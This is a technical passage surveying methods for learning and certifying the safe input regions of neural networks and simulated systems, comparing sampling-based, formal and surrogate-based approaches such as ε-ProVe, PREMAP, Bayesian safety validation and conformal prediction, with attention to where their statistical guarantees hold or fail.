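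The work needed to compute a safe region exactly can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In the networks discussed here, each neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ and outputs $\max(z, 0)$, the ReLU function. A neuron is active when $z > 0$. The network is linear wherever the same neurons stay active, so each pattern of active and inactive neurons can produce a different linear piece. A network with 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, although many of them never occur. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give this growth as the reason exact methods don't scale.

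AllDNN-Verification is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Computer scientists don't expect an efficient algorithm for such problems to exist. Full access to the weights makes exact answers possible in principle, but computing them is still impractical for large networks.

Estimating the size of the safe set is much easier when the set is large. The Monte Carlo method runs the network on random inputs and counts the safe ones. With a million runs, it can estimate a safe share of 68 percent to within about 0.1 percentage points, but it would probably find no safe inputs if only one in a billion were safe.

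### Keeping, discarding and splitting boxes

ε-ProVe, the sampling method from the same paper, replaces the verifier with random runs. It needs only the network's outputs, and starts with the whole domain as one box:

1. Draw 3,500 random inputs from the box and run the network on each.
2. If all the runs are safe, add the box to the learned region.
3. If all the runs are unsafe, discard the box.
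4. Otherwise, split the box in two and repeat the test on each part with new samples.

Marzari and colleagues left a box out of the region if it was still mixed after 18 splits. Because every box gets its own samples, the Wilks bound applies to the boxes that pass. They aimed for a purity of at least 99.5 percent in every box, with 99.9 percent confidence overall.

They tested ε-ProVe on three kinds of network. The smallest have two inputs and 64 neurons. The navigation networks steer a robot using 22 inputs, and the specification forbids an unsafe action when, for example, an obstacle is straight ahead. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose networks use five inputs to advise whether and how sharply to turn. The table compares the learned regions with the safe share of each domain:

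| Network | Inputs | Boxes | Learned region | Safe share | Source of safe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network 20 | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% | Exact count |
| Small network 56 | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% | Exact count |
| Small network 68 | 2 | 252 | 31.07% | 31.72% | Exact count |
| Navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | Monte Carlo |
| Navigation 3 | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 55.93% | Monte Carlo |
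| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | Monte Carlo |

For small network 20, the exact count took 234 minutes and ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds. Dividing the region's size by the safe share gives coverage of 98 to 99 percent for the small networks, about 95 percent for the navigation networks and 98 percent for ACAS Xu. These figures are accurate only if the regions are almost pure, because a region of the right size could still include unsafe inputs and miss safe ones. The Monte Carlo comparisons therefore depend on the purity guarantee.

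The researchers checked purity exactly for small network 68 by counting the violations in each of its 252 boxes. They found none in 250 of them. The other two had unsafe shares of 0.031 and 0.0488 percent, both less than a tenth of the permitted 0.5 percent. Both boxes are also tiny, and together their unsafe parts make up about one part in 60 million of the learned region. The search had split the domain most finely near the boundary, so a box that wrongly passed there could add little to the region's unsafe share.

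In two easier tests, on one navigation network and one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe accepted the whole domain as a single box, and the formal verifier VeriNet confirmed that both networks were entirely safe. Sampling alone could not have established this, because even if one input in 10,000 had been unsafe, there would have been about a 70 percent chance that all 3,500 runs were safe.

The ACAS Xu results also show how strict the acceptance rule is. For network 2.9, about 99.7 percent of the domain is safe, so the whole domain meets the 99.5 percent target. ε-ProVe still divided it into 767 boxes and left out part of the safe set, because a single failure among the 3,500 runs forces a split. Allowing a few failures, with more samples to compensate, could have avoided this.

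How the method splits a box has little effect on coverage but a large effect on the number of boxes. The default rule splits on the input and at the position that best separate the safe samples from the unsafe ones. When the researchers chose the input at random, the number of boxes for ACAS Xu 2.1 rose from 2,462 to more than 22,000.

### The coverage theorem and the experiments

Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower limit on coverage. Scale each of the $d$ inputs to run from 0 to 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the side of the smallest box that the search considers. Suppose that the safe set can be divided into boxes whose sides are all at least $k\varepsilon$. Then, with the stated confidence,

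$$\text{coverage} \ge \left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^d \quad\text{if}\quad R > 1 - \varepsilon^d,$$

where $R$ is the required purity. The fraction allows for the search's grid being out of line with the safe boxes, which can cost up to one grid cell at each end.

The condition on $R$ keeps the search from discarding safe inputs. Suppose a small safe box of volume $\varepsilon^d$ lies inside a large box that is otherwise unsafe. If all the samples from the large box are unsafe, the search discards the whole box, including the safe part. The condition makes this very unlikely by ensuring that the safe part fills more than a fraction $1-R$ of the large box.

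With $R = 0.995$, $\varepsilon$ must be larger than $0.005^{1/d}$, which is about 0.07 for two inputs. A safe set made of blocks 0.22 wide then has $k = 3$, and the theorem guarantees only 11 percent coverage, whereas the coverage measured in the experiments was 98 percent or more.

For 22 inputs, $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed about 0.79. The theorem gives a useful limit only if $k$ is at least 3, so the safe blocks would have to be more than 2.3 wide in a domain 1 wide. Even with five inputs, $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed 0.35, and three cells of that width don't fit side by side in the domain. At this purity, the theorem therefore gives no coverage guarantee for any network with more than four inputs, including all the navigation and ACAS Xu networks. Using $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with 22 inputs would take about $7 \times 10^{22}$ samples per box.

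High coverage for these networks is thus an experimental result and may depend on the networks tested, whereas the purity guarantee does not. Eighteen splits can divide at most 18 of the 22 inputs, so every box for the navigation networks leaves at least four inputs at their full range. Such boxes can capture 95 percent of the safe set only if the specification depends mainly on a few of the inputs in each part of the domain. Coverage could be much lower for a network whose outcome depended on all 22 inputs at once.

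### Fewer boxes from random trees

A region made of 2,462 boxes is hard for a person to read. RF-ProVe, the later method from Marzari and colleagues, aims for fewer boxes. ε-ProVe builds its region from a single sequence of splits, so one cut through a large safe area breaks it up for good. RF-ProVe builds many different divisions of the same domain and takes the best boxes from each:

1. Run the network on 20,000 random inputs from the domain.
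2. Build a decision tree on a random selection of these runs. The tree splits the domain up to five times in a row, each time choosing a cut that separates safe from unsafe samples.
3. Take the boxes at the ends of the tree that contain only safe samples.
4. Accept a box if it already contains 1,379 safe samples, the number from Wilks's formula. Otherwise, draw 1,379 new inputs inside the box and accept it only if all of them are safe.
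5. Add boxes from further trees until the estimated coverage reaches a target.

Boxes accepted without new samples do not meet the independence condition of the Wilks bound, because the samples used to check them also shaped them. The resulting error is probably modest with so many samples. As a rough guide, the scenario approach's limit on the average error, $m/(K+1)$, is about 0.36 percent for $m = 5$ cuts and $K = 1{,}379$ samples. That is below the permitted 0.5 percent, but a limit on the average doesn't provide the 99.9 percent confidence the method is meant to give.

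Removing the shortcut would take fewer than 20,000 new runs per tree. The boxes of a single tree don't overlap, so at most 14 of them can each contain 1,379 of the 20,000 samples, and only those boxes would have to be tested again.

The method also doesn't correct for the number of boxes tested, which can reach 8,000 for a forest of 500 trees. The 99.9 percent confidence therefore applies to each box separately, not to the whole region.

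RF-ProVe also has a coverage theorem, but for depth 5 and four inputs the theorem requires at least 1.4 billion training samples, while the experiments use 20,000. In practice, the method estimates coverage from a separate set of random runs.

In a further test on synthetic data, the researchers raised the number of inputs from 2 to 30 and allowed an unsafe share of up to 5 percent. Coverage stayed above 75 percent and the unsafe share stayed below 5 percent throughout. A tree of depth 5 can restrict at most five inputs in any one box, so this result also depends on the safe set being one that such boxes can describe.

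### Proving a region from the weights

PREMAP finds an under-approximation with no unsafe inputs at all, but it needs the weights. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that bound it. If a neuron's weighted sum $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, its output satisfies

$$\alpha z \le \max(z, 0) \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}$$

for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Combining these lines through all the layers gives a linear function that never exceeds the network's safety margin. Every input at which this function is zero or more is therefore safe.

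For example, a network with one input $x$ between −2 and 4 and a safety margin of $1 - \max(x, 0)$ is safe up to $x = 1$. The linear upper bound on the ReLU is $\frac{2}{3}(x+2)$, so the margin is at least $1 - \frac{2}{3}(x+2)$. This lower bound is nonnegative only up to $x = -0.5$, so it covers 50 percent of the safe set. PREMAP can then split the domain at $x = 0$, where the neuron switches on. The margin is exactly 1 below zero and exactly $1 - x$ above it, so the two parts together recover the entire safe set.

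In a larger network, PREMAP repeatedly splits the part of the domain where the estimated gap between the true and approximate sets is largest. It can split on an input or on a neuron. It uses random samples to decide where to split and to estimate the coverage, but the proof that the region is safe does not depend on them. A user can stop at any time and still have a valid under-approximation.

Marzari and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with PREMAP, ε-ProVe and an exact method on four tasks. One task uses VCAS, which is also an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In the other three, networks balance a pole on a cart, land a simulated spacecraft and bring an aircraft back into formation. The target coverage was 90 percent for VCAS and the formation task, and 75 percent for the other two.

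| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Unsafe share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Pole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| Pole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| Pole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
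| Spacecraft | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
| Spacecraft | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| Spacecraft | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Formation | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Formation | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Formation | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe needed the fewest pieces in the three control tasks and tied with PREMAP on VCAS. The difference was largest in the formation task, where PREMAP missed the target and ε-ProVe ran into memory problems before reaching it. ε-ProVe finished sooner than RF-ProVe on the pole and spacecraft tasks. The coverage figures for the approximate methods come from 10,000 samples and have a sampling error of several tenths of a percentage point, so the true coverage for a reported 90.08 percent could easily be slightly below the target.

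The numbers of pieces aren't fully comparable, because PREMAP's pieces can have slanted sides, although Marzari and colleagues describe all the methods as returning boxes aligned with the axes. A slanted piece can follow the boundary more closely, but it is harder to read than a box, which is just a list of ranges.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduced PREMAP2, a version of PREMAP that computes tighter bounds and chooses more carefully which neuron to split. It ran at least ten times faster than PREMAP on control tasks. RF-ProVe was about ten times faster than PREMAP in the formation task, so PREMAP2 might close much of that gap, but the comparison didn't include it. PREMAP2 also handles convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and can weight inputs by their probability.

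These tests measure only how well each method recovers the set of inputs that meet a specification, not whether the controlled system stays safe. For the pole, for example, the specification is that the network ranks the first of its two actions above the second, so the "safe set" can include states from which the pole will fall.

### Proposing regions from data and verifying them

A tester can also combine sampling with proof by using data to find promising regions and a verifier to check them, so the verifier doesn't have to search the whole domain. The exact check of small network 68 did this in effect. Dropping the two impure boxes would leave 250 boxes with no violations and barely reduce coverage.

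Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) built a method around this idea in *DeepSafe*. It groups nearby inputs with known correct labels into clusters, dividing them until each cluster has a single label. It then draws a ball around each cluster's center, with a radius equal to the average distance of the cluster's points from the center. The verifier Reluplex checks whether the network scores any other label higher than the cluster's label anywhere in the ball, and returns either a proof or a counterexample.

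For one ACAS Xu network, Gopinath and colleagues grouped about 2.7 million labeled inputs into 7,100 clusters with more than one input. They gave Reluplex up to 12 hours for each of the 40 densest clusters. It proved 18 completely safe and another 9 safe from some of the wrong labels, and found counterexamples in 6. In 3 others, it timed out on every label. In 2 of the 6 clusters with counterexamples, none remained when the researchers restricted the search to more realistic inputs.

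The proofs cover less space than the clusters suggest. The clustering used straight-line distance, but Reluplex could only handle the sum of the distances along each axis. Each proof therefore covers a diamond that fits inside the cluster's ball and has the same radius. In five dimensions, the diamond has about 5 percent of the ball's volume.

The method did much worse on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs each. Reluplex found counterexamples in each of the ten densest clusters. Even clusters whose examples were all correctly labeled and showed the same digit contained other images that the network misread. Random sampling might well have missed those images if they filled only a tiny part of each cluster, so a tester relying on it could have accepted regions that a verifier would reject.

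Once a verifier has proved a region, engineers can use it in a larger proof. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, report 177 proved regions for ACAS Xu, of which 125 are safe from every wrong label and 52 from specific ones. One of them is the set of inputs $x$, scaled to a common range, for which

$$\|x - (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33)\|_1 \le 0.28,$$

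where the double bars denote the sum of the distances along each axis. For every such input, the network reports that there is no conflict with the other aircraft. If each input runs over a range of width 1, this region fills about 0.05 percent of the input space.

Păsăreanu and colleagues treat each region as a contract, with an assumption about the input and a guarantee about the output. In their example, a car has to stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. One proof shows that the network recognizes a red light in every image in a region. Another shows that the brakes stop the car in time whenever they receive the signal "red". Together, the proofs show that the car stops in time, so no one has to analyze the network and the car as one system. The conclusion holds only for images inside the proved regions, so the car needs a safe response for all others.

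A region learned only from samples can't directly replace the proved one. If up to 0.5 percent of the learned region is unsafe, the guarantee fails for some images, and the final proof would have to account for how often those images occur.

### "No violation found" and "no violation exists"

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how seven verifiers competed on the same networks and specifications. For each case, a tool could answer that the specification holds, report a violation or give no answer. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, so they needed more than 15 correct answers for every wrong one to score above zero. A tool that reported a violation had to supply a counterexample, which the organizers replayed.

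One of the tools, SobolBox, treats the network as a black box. It spreads test points evenly over the inputs, then uses an optimizer to search for the lowest and highest outputs. If the range of outputs it finds meets the specification, SobolBox reports that the specification holds. Its developer describes this result as "high-confidence but unsound", meaning it can be wrong.

In the main part of the competition, the organizers at first accepted 1,122 of SobolBox's answers that a specification holds and counted 55 of its results as wrong. No other tool had more than 5. Because rounding could make a counterexample fail when replayed on different hardware, the organizers scored the competition again and accepted counterexamples that came within a millionth of violating the specification. SobolBox then had 437 wrong results, while α,β-CROWN, the formal verifier that won, had none under either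 rule.

The increase came entirely from safeNLP, a set of 1,080 cases with small sentence classifiers. The task in each case is to determine whether a network gives the right label throughout a box in a 30-dimensional input space. The organizers had at first accepted SobolBox's answer that the specification holds in 795 cases, but 382 of these had a counterexample under the second rule. The violations were borderline, and a user might not care about an error of a millionth, but sampling tends to miss such small or narrow exceptions.

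SobolBox's mistake was to give a yes-or-no answer to a question that sampling can't settle. ε-ProVe makes a weaker claim, that at most 0.5 percent of a box is unsafe, and an exact count confirmed it for all 252 boxes of small network 68. Two of those boxes did contain some unsafe inputs, though, so calling either one safe would have been a wrong answer under the competition's rules.

Formal verifiers also give wrong answers, because their proofs depend on correct software and careful handling of rounding. One set of 50 cases tests the verifiers, and α,β-CROWN found a violation in every case. Under the second rule, the organizers counted 12 wrong answers from the verifier NeuralSAT and 18 from the verifier CORA. In the longer term, Kaulen and colleagues want to require every tool to supply a proof when it reports that a specification holds. Another program could then check the proof, much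 as the organizers already replay counterexamples.

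## Simulation studies that fit a surrogate

Sampling is much slower with a flight simulator than with a small network. At a minute per run, the 1,379 random runs used to certify one box take 23 hours. Testers therefore fit a surrogate to a limited number of simulator runs, then use it to choose the next runs or to estimate the outcomes of runs they don't have time to do.

*SimFusion* (2026) measures the benefit of using a surrogate to test automated driving systems. Testing with the surrogate produced about as many tests as a fast, crude simulator did, but found up to 12 times as many failures. The failure count doesn't show how well the surrogate maps the safe set, though. Judging that requires examining how researchers fit and check the surrogate.

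### Bayesian safety validation

Bayesian safety validation, the method that Moss and colleagues used on the runway detector, fits a Gaussian process to outcomes that are only pass or fail. A Gaussian process fitted directly to zeros and ones could predict impossible probabilities, such as 1.2. The researchers therefore code each failure as a positive number and each safe run as an equally large negative number. They fit the process to those numbers and convert its prediction $z(x)$ into a probability of failure:

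$$\pi(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s z(x)}}.$$

The constant $s$ sets how sharply the probability changes. The predicted boundary lies where $z(x) = 0$ and $\pi(x)$ is one half.

Each round adds three runs, each chosen by a different rule. Let $\sigma(x)$ be the surrogate's uncertainty, $p(x)$ the input distribution, $t$ the round number and $c$ a constant.

- Exploration picks the input with the largest $\sigma(x)\,p(x)^{1/(ct)}$, which favors inputs that are both uncertain and likely in use.
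- Boundary refinement picks the input with the largest $\big[\pi(x)(1-\pi(x)) + 0.1\,\sigma(x)\big]\,p(x)^{1/(ct)}$. The product $\pi(1-\pi)$ peaks at the predicted boundary.
- Failure sampling draws a random input from $p$, restricted to places where $\pi(x) + 0.1\,\sigma(x)$ is at least one half.

The exponent $1/(ct)$ makes the input distribution matter less over time. With $c = 1$, an input that is 100 times less likely than another needs 100 times the other's uncertainty to be chosen over it in the first exploration round, but only 1.6 times in the tenth.

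Because these rules deliberately seek out failures, the share of runs that fail greatly overstates the failure probability in use. Importance sampling corrects for this. If a tester draws inputs from a distribution $q$ instead of $p$, each outcome gets the weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right].$$

Suppose one approach in 1,000 is very steep, and a tester makes 500 of 1,000 runs on very steep approaches. Each of those 500 runs gets a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. If 250 of them fail and no other runs do, the estimated failure probability is $250 \times 0.002 / 1{,}000$, or 0.05 percent.

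For systems whose outcomes don't vary at random, Moss and colleagues apply the weights to the surrogate's predictions instead of to real outcomes. They evaluate the surrogate on a grid of 500 by 500 inputs and compute

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{\pi(x_i) \ge 0.5\}}{\sum_i p(x_i)}.$$

This takes 250,000 predictions and no further simulation, but any part of the domain that the surrogate misclassifies goes straight into the estimate.

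### Tests on known functions

Moss and colleagues first tried the method on three artificial problems with two inputs and known failure regions. After 999 runs, its estimates of the failure probability were off by 0.7 percent or less. They also fitted the same Gaussian process to runs chosen without regard to earlier results, for instance on an even grid or at random. Those estimates were off by 17 to 58 percent on two of the problems, but on the third, the estimate from the even grid was within 0.3 percent.

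The maps were also more accurate with the three rules. The surrogate classified at least 99.8 percent of the domain correctly, compared with 98.6 to 99.4 percent with the other selections. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) warns that evenly spread runs can miss failure regions altogether when the budget is small.

To see what each rule contributes, the researchers repeated one problem with only 90 runs and every combination of rules, averaging the results over five repetitions. The problem has two separate square failure regions, and inputs are less likely to fall in one than the other during use.

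| Rules | Relative error in failure probability | Domain classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 0.044 | 97.95% |
| Boundary refinement | 0.94 | 95.98% |
| Failure sampling | 0.22 | 96.04% |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 0.18 | 98.01% |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 0.25 | 96.47% |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 0.10 | 97.61% |
| All three | 0.036 | 97.77% |

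Boundary refinement alone did badly because it can use the whole budget on the edges of one square and never find the other. The two unsafe squares fill about 5 percent of the domain, so a surrogate that predicted "safe" everywhere would classify about 95 percent of it correctly, and boundary refinement barely improved on that.

All three rules together gave the smallest error in the estimated failure probability (0.036), but exploration alone came close (0.044), and five repetitions are too few to distinguish them. For mapping the region, exploration with boundary refinement did slightly better than all three together. Failure sampling concentrates on likely failures, which helps the probability estimate more than the map.

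### The runway detector

For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues ran 999 simulated approaches in 333 rounds, varying the glide angle and distance. The network missed the runway in 571 of them. After weighting, the estimated failure probability was 0.0058, so 999 approaches drawn from the input distribution would have produced about 6 failures. The estimate settled after just over 400 runs. The surrogate showed several separate failure regions.

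The researchers had no true map to compare their estimate with. An estimate that stops changing may still be wrong, because the sampling may have missed a region entirely. Under their input distribution, a failure region of 0.1 degrees by 0.1 nautical miles among the most likely approaches would have a probability of about 0.6 percent. Missing it would make the estimated failure probability half its true value, although the region fills only 0.04 percent of the domain. The runs were densest among the likely approaches, which makes missing such a region less likely but doesn't rule it out.

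A direct check is possible, but estimating a failure probability of 0.0058 from random approaches, with a standard error of a tenth of that value, would take about 17,000 runs.

The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of angles and distances. If operations change, the tester can reweight the surrogate's predictions without new simulations. But the sampling rules placed most runs where the old distribution was high, so the surrogate may be inaccurate for the new approaches.

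The calculation was easy because the domain had only two dimensions. A grid with 500 steps per parameter has 250,000 points in two dimensions and about 31 trillion in five. Moss and colleagues suggest replacing the grid with adaptive importance sampling when there are more parameters. The time to fit the Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of runs.

Rare failures are harder still, because a small error in the boundary is large relative to a small failure region. In a four-input test in *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026), one surrogate for the whole domain gave an error of about 3 percent when the failure probability was 1 percent, but 49.5 percent when it was 0.1 percent. Adding a second surrogate near the boundary cut the 49.5 percent error to 0.9 percent.

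### Adding a guarantee with new runs

Bayesian safety validation has no finite-sample guarantee, because its estimate for the detector comes from the surrogate. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a surrogate only to decide where to sample, and take the outcomes from the real simulator. They begin with a candidate safe region, typically one computed from a simplified model, and then proceed as follows:

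1. Fit a Gaussian process to pass-or-fail runs inside the region and draw a shape around the part where failures seem likely.
2. Draw new inputs from a mixture. With probability $\alpha$, an input comes from the suspicious part, and otherwise it comes from the ordinary input distribution.
3. Run the simulator on each new input and weight every failure by $p(x)/q(x)$.
4. Compute an upper limit on the failure probability from the weighted results.

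Because some inputs still come from the ordinary distribution, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. With confidence $1-\beta$, the failure probability is then at most

$$\bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\bar Z$ and $\hat V$ are the average and variance of the $N$ weighted results. A poor surrogate makes the limit loose but not invalid.

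Dietrich and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to brake behind another. They computed the candidate region for a car that brakes at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that could brake at only 3 m/s². The gap between the limit and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt N$ for ordinary random sampling.

The importance sampling limit converges faster than the ordinary one but can require more runs. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 99.9 percent confidence, its last term alone is about $35.5/N$, so showing that at most 0.5 percent of a region is unsafe would take at least 7,100 runs, even if none failed. Wilks's formula requires 1,379 runs with no failures. Even with a perfect surrogate, the importance sampling limit is tighter than the ordinary one only when an ordinary sample of the same size would contain roughly 100 failures or more. Importance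 sampling is therefore better for accurately estimating the unsafe fraction of a flawed region, while a simple random test is better for certifying a region that is almost entirely safe.

Other researchers give the sampling distribution a more flexible shape. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a Gaussian process to find inputs that probably cause failures and then fits a smooth density to them. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses normalizing flows, which are neural networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one.

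### Conformal prediction

Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, use conformal prediction to attach an error margin to a surrogate. Their method needs a numerical safety margin $g(x)$, which is positive when a run meets the specification. For one box of the parameter space, it works like this:

1. Draw random inputs from the box, run the simulator and record the safety margins.
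2. Fit a surrogate $\hat g$ to half of the runs.
3. Compute the error $|g(x) - \hat g(x)|$ on each of the $n$ held-out runs and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Let $d$ be the error at position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

For a new random input from the box, the true margin lies within $d$ of the prediction with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 99 held-out runs and a target of 95 percent, $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so $d$ is the 95th smallest held-out error. The guarantee holds because the new run's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors (its own and the 99 held-out ones), so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the 95 smallest. This is true for any surrogate and any input distribution.

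The method labels the box safe if the lowest prediction anywhere in it, minus $d$, is above zero, and unsafe if the highest prediction plus $d$ is below zero. Any other box is undecided, so the method splits it and repeats the procedure on each part with new runs. An undecided box at the minimum size counts as unsafe if any of its runs failed, and otherwise stays undecided.

Fan and colleagues applied this method to several simulated systems with a target of 95 percent. One was a lane-keeping controller that uses a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The two parameters were the car's initial sideways position and heading error. When the requirement was a limit on the heading error, the method labeled the whole domain safe. When the stricter requirement was that the car settle near the center of the lane within two seconds and stay there, it labeled 77.2 percent of the domain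 safe, 22.0 percent unsafe and 0.8 percent undecided.

The results were worse for an F-16 autopilot that pulls the aircraft up to avoid hitting the ground. Its safe and unsafe starting conditions alternate irregularly, and the method labeled only 3.9 percent of the domain safe. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the result matches the true map poorly and suggest using more runs per box or a different surrogate.

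Splitting also takes many simulations. For a simple problem in which a weak car has to climb a hill, the best splitting rule produced 364 boxes. It cuts each undecided box into four, so producing 364 final boxes requires testing 485. At 100 runs per box, that is 48,500 simulations for two parameters. With ten parameters, cutting one box in two along every parameter would create 1,024 boxes.

### What the 95 percent refers to

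The 95 percent in conformal prediction is an average over new inputs and over sets of held-out runs, so one particular set can produce a margin that is too small. With 99 held-out runs, the interval covers less than 95 percent of new inputs about 44 percent of the time. If the tester uses the largest of the 99 errors instead of the 95th smallest, the confidence of covering at least 95 percent rises to $1 - 0.95^{99}$, or 99.4 percent, by Wilks's formula.

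The difference matters when the tester keeps only the boxes labeled safe. If a fifth of a box is unsafe and the method labels the box safe, the predicted interval must have missed the true margin for every unsafe input in it. Such misses happen at most 5 percent of the time overall, so the method can label the box safe at most one time in four, because $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$. That limit is weak for a method that may test hundreds of boxes. Fan and colleagues conclude that inputs from the boxes labeled safe are safe with 95 percent probability, but their argument doesn't account for selecting those boxes based on the results.

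With fewer than 19 held-out runs, the formula for 95 percent gives a position beyond the end of the list, so no finite margin is large enough. Fan and colleagues nevertheless write that their method can provide the required guarantee "with any number of samples".

This affects their largest example, a simulator of blood glucose in a patient with diabetes, whose ten parameters are the times and sizes of five daily meals. Each box gets ten runs, half of them held out, so $k$ is 6 but there are only five errors. Using the largest of the five would give an average guarantee of only 83 percent. The method labeled the whole domain safe, but 6.6 percent of it was unsafe according to the researchers' own reference data.

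A related error is to fit one surrogate to the whole domain and then declare safe every input where the prediction minus $d$ is positive. As with the scenario bound, the 5 percent of inputs that break the guarantee could all lie inside the declared region. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this as a problem of selective inference, in which a guarantee that holds on average can fail for cases selected using the data. Choosing inputs with high predictions tends to include those where the surrogate's prediction is too high.

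The simplest remedy is to fix the region and then test it with new random runs from inside it, as with any other learned region. If no new runs are possible, the tester can choose a cutoff for the predicted margin in advance and calibrate only with held-out runs above it. If 20 of the 99 held-out runs are above the cutoff, $k$ is 20, and $d$ is the largest of their errors. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops methods for more complicated selection rules, including rules that depend on the held-out data.

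A tester may also want the guarantee to hold separately for different groups of runs, such as those in daylight and those in darkness. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) discusses such guarantees and shows how to choose among several predictors without losing them. Each group needs enough held-out runs of its own, and the guarantee still holds only on average within a group.

### Probabilistic safety regions

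Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, obtain a region with high confidence from pass-or-fail outcomes alone. Their surrogate is a classifier that scores each input and classifies it as safe if the score is below zero. They make the classifier scalable by adding a number $\rho$ to every score, so raising $\rho$ shrinks the region it classifies as safe.

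After training the classifier, they choose $\rho$ with $n$ new random runs. For each run that was actually unsafe, they compute the value of $\rho$ at which that input would just drop out of the region. They then set $\rho$ to the $r$-th largest of these values, which leaves $r-1$ unsafe runs inside. With confidence $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr[x \in L \text{ and } x \text{ is unsafe}] \le \varepsilon,$$

provided that $n$ is large enough for a box test that tolerates $r-1$ failures, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $1-R$. This holds if $n \ge \frac{7.47}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ and $r$ is $\varepsilon n/2$, rounded up. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, this gives 10,320 runs and $r = 52$.

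The study tested the method on a simulated platoon, a line of vehicles driving close together, whose leader suddenly brakes. The inputs included the number of vehicles, their speed and spacing, the braking force and the quality of the radio link. The study tried nine settings for each of three types of classifier and compared how many safe runs the resulting regions kept. Trying $m$ settings multiplies $\delta$ by $m$, which makes little difference when $\delta$ is one millionth.

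At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the smallest region contained 825 of the safe runs used to choose $\rho$, and the largest contained 5,378. Each region also contained 51 unsafe runs, so about 5.8 percent of the runs in the smallest region were unsafe, compared with 0.9 percent in the largest. Both regions had the same guarantee, which, like the scenario bound, limits the unsafe part as a share of all inputs rather than of the region.

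Carlevaro and colleagues describe the guarantee as limiting the chance that an input in the region is unsafe, but the theorem limits the chance that an input is both in the region and unsafe. They also report collision rates of 1 to 4 percent as shares of all test runs. On that reading, rates above 1 percent would violate the guarantee, so most of the figures make more sense as shares of the runs in the region. *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions* (2025), which applies such regions to robots moving among people, states the stronger guarantee about purity, which the 2023 theorem doesn't establish.

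### More parameters

None of these guarantees prevents the learned region from becoming tiny when the surrogate is poor, and good surrogates are harder to fit with many parameters. *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026) replaces one detailed search of the whole space with searches in several small boxes, called trust regions. Each box has its own Gaussian process and moves toward the point where the predicted value is closest to the threshold. A box grows if the boundary seems to pass through it and shrinks if not. When a box shrinks below half its initial volume, the algorithm starts a new one where a Gaussian process for the whole domain is uncertain or predicts a value near the threshold.

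Ngo and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods for the same number of runs, on problems with 2 to 1,000 inputs. Their proof of accuracy covers only the points outside the trust regions. Those points make up most of the domain, but the trust regions lie on the boundary, where mistakes are most likely. The definition of accuracy also weights both kinds of mistake equally, so a tester who wants an under-approximation still has to check its purity.

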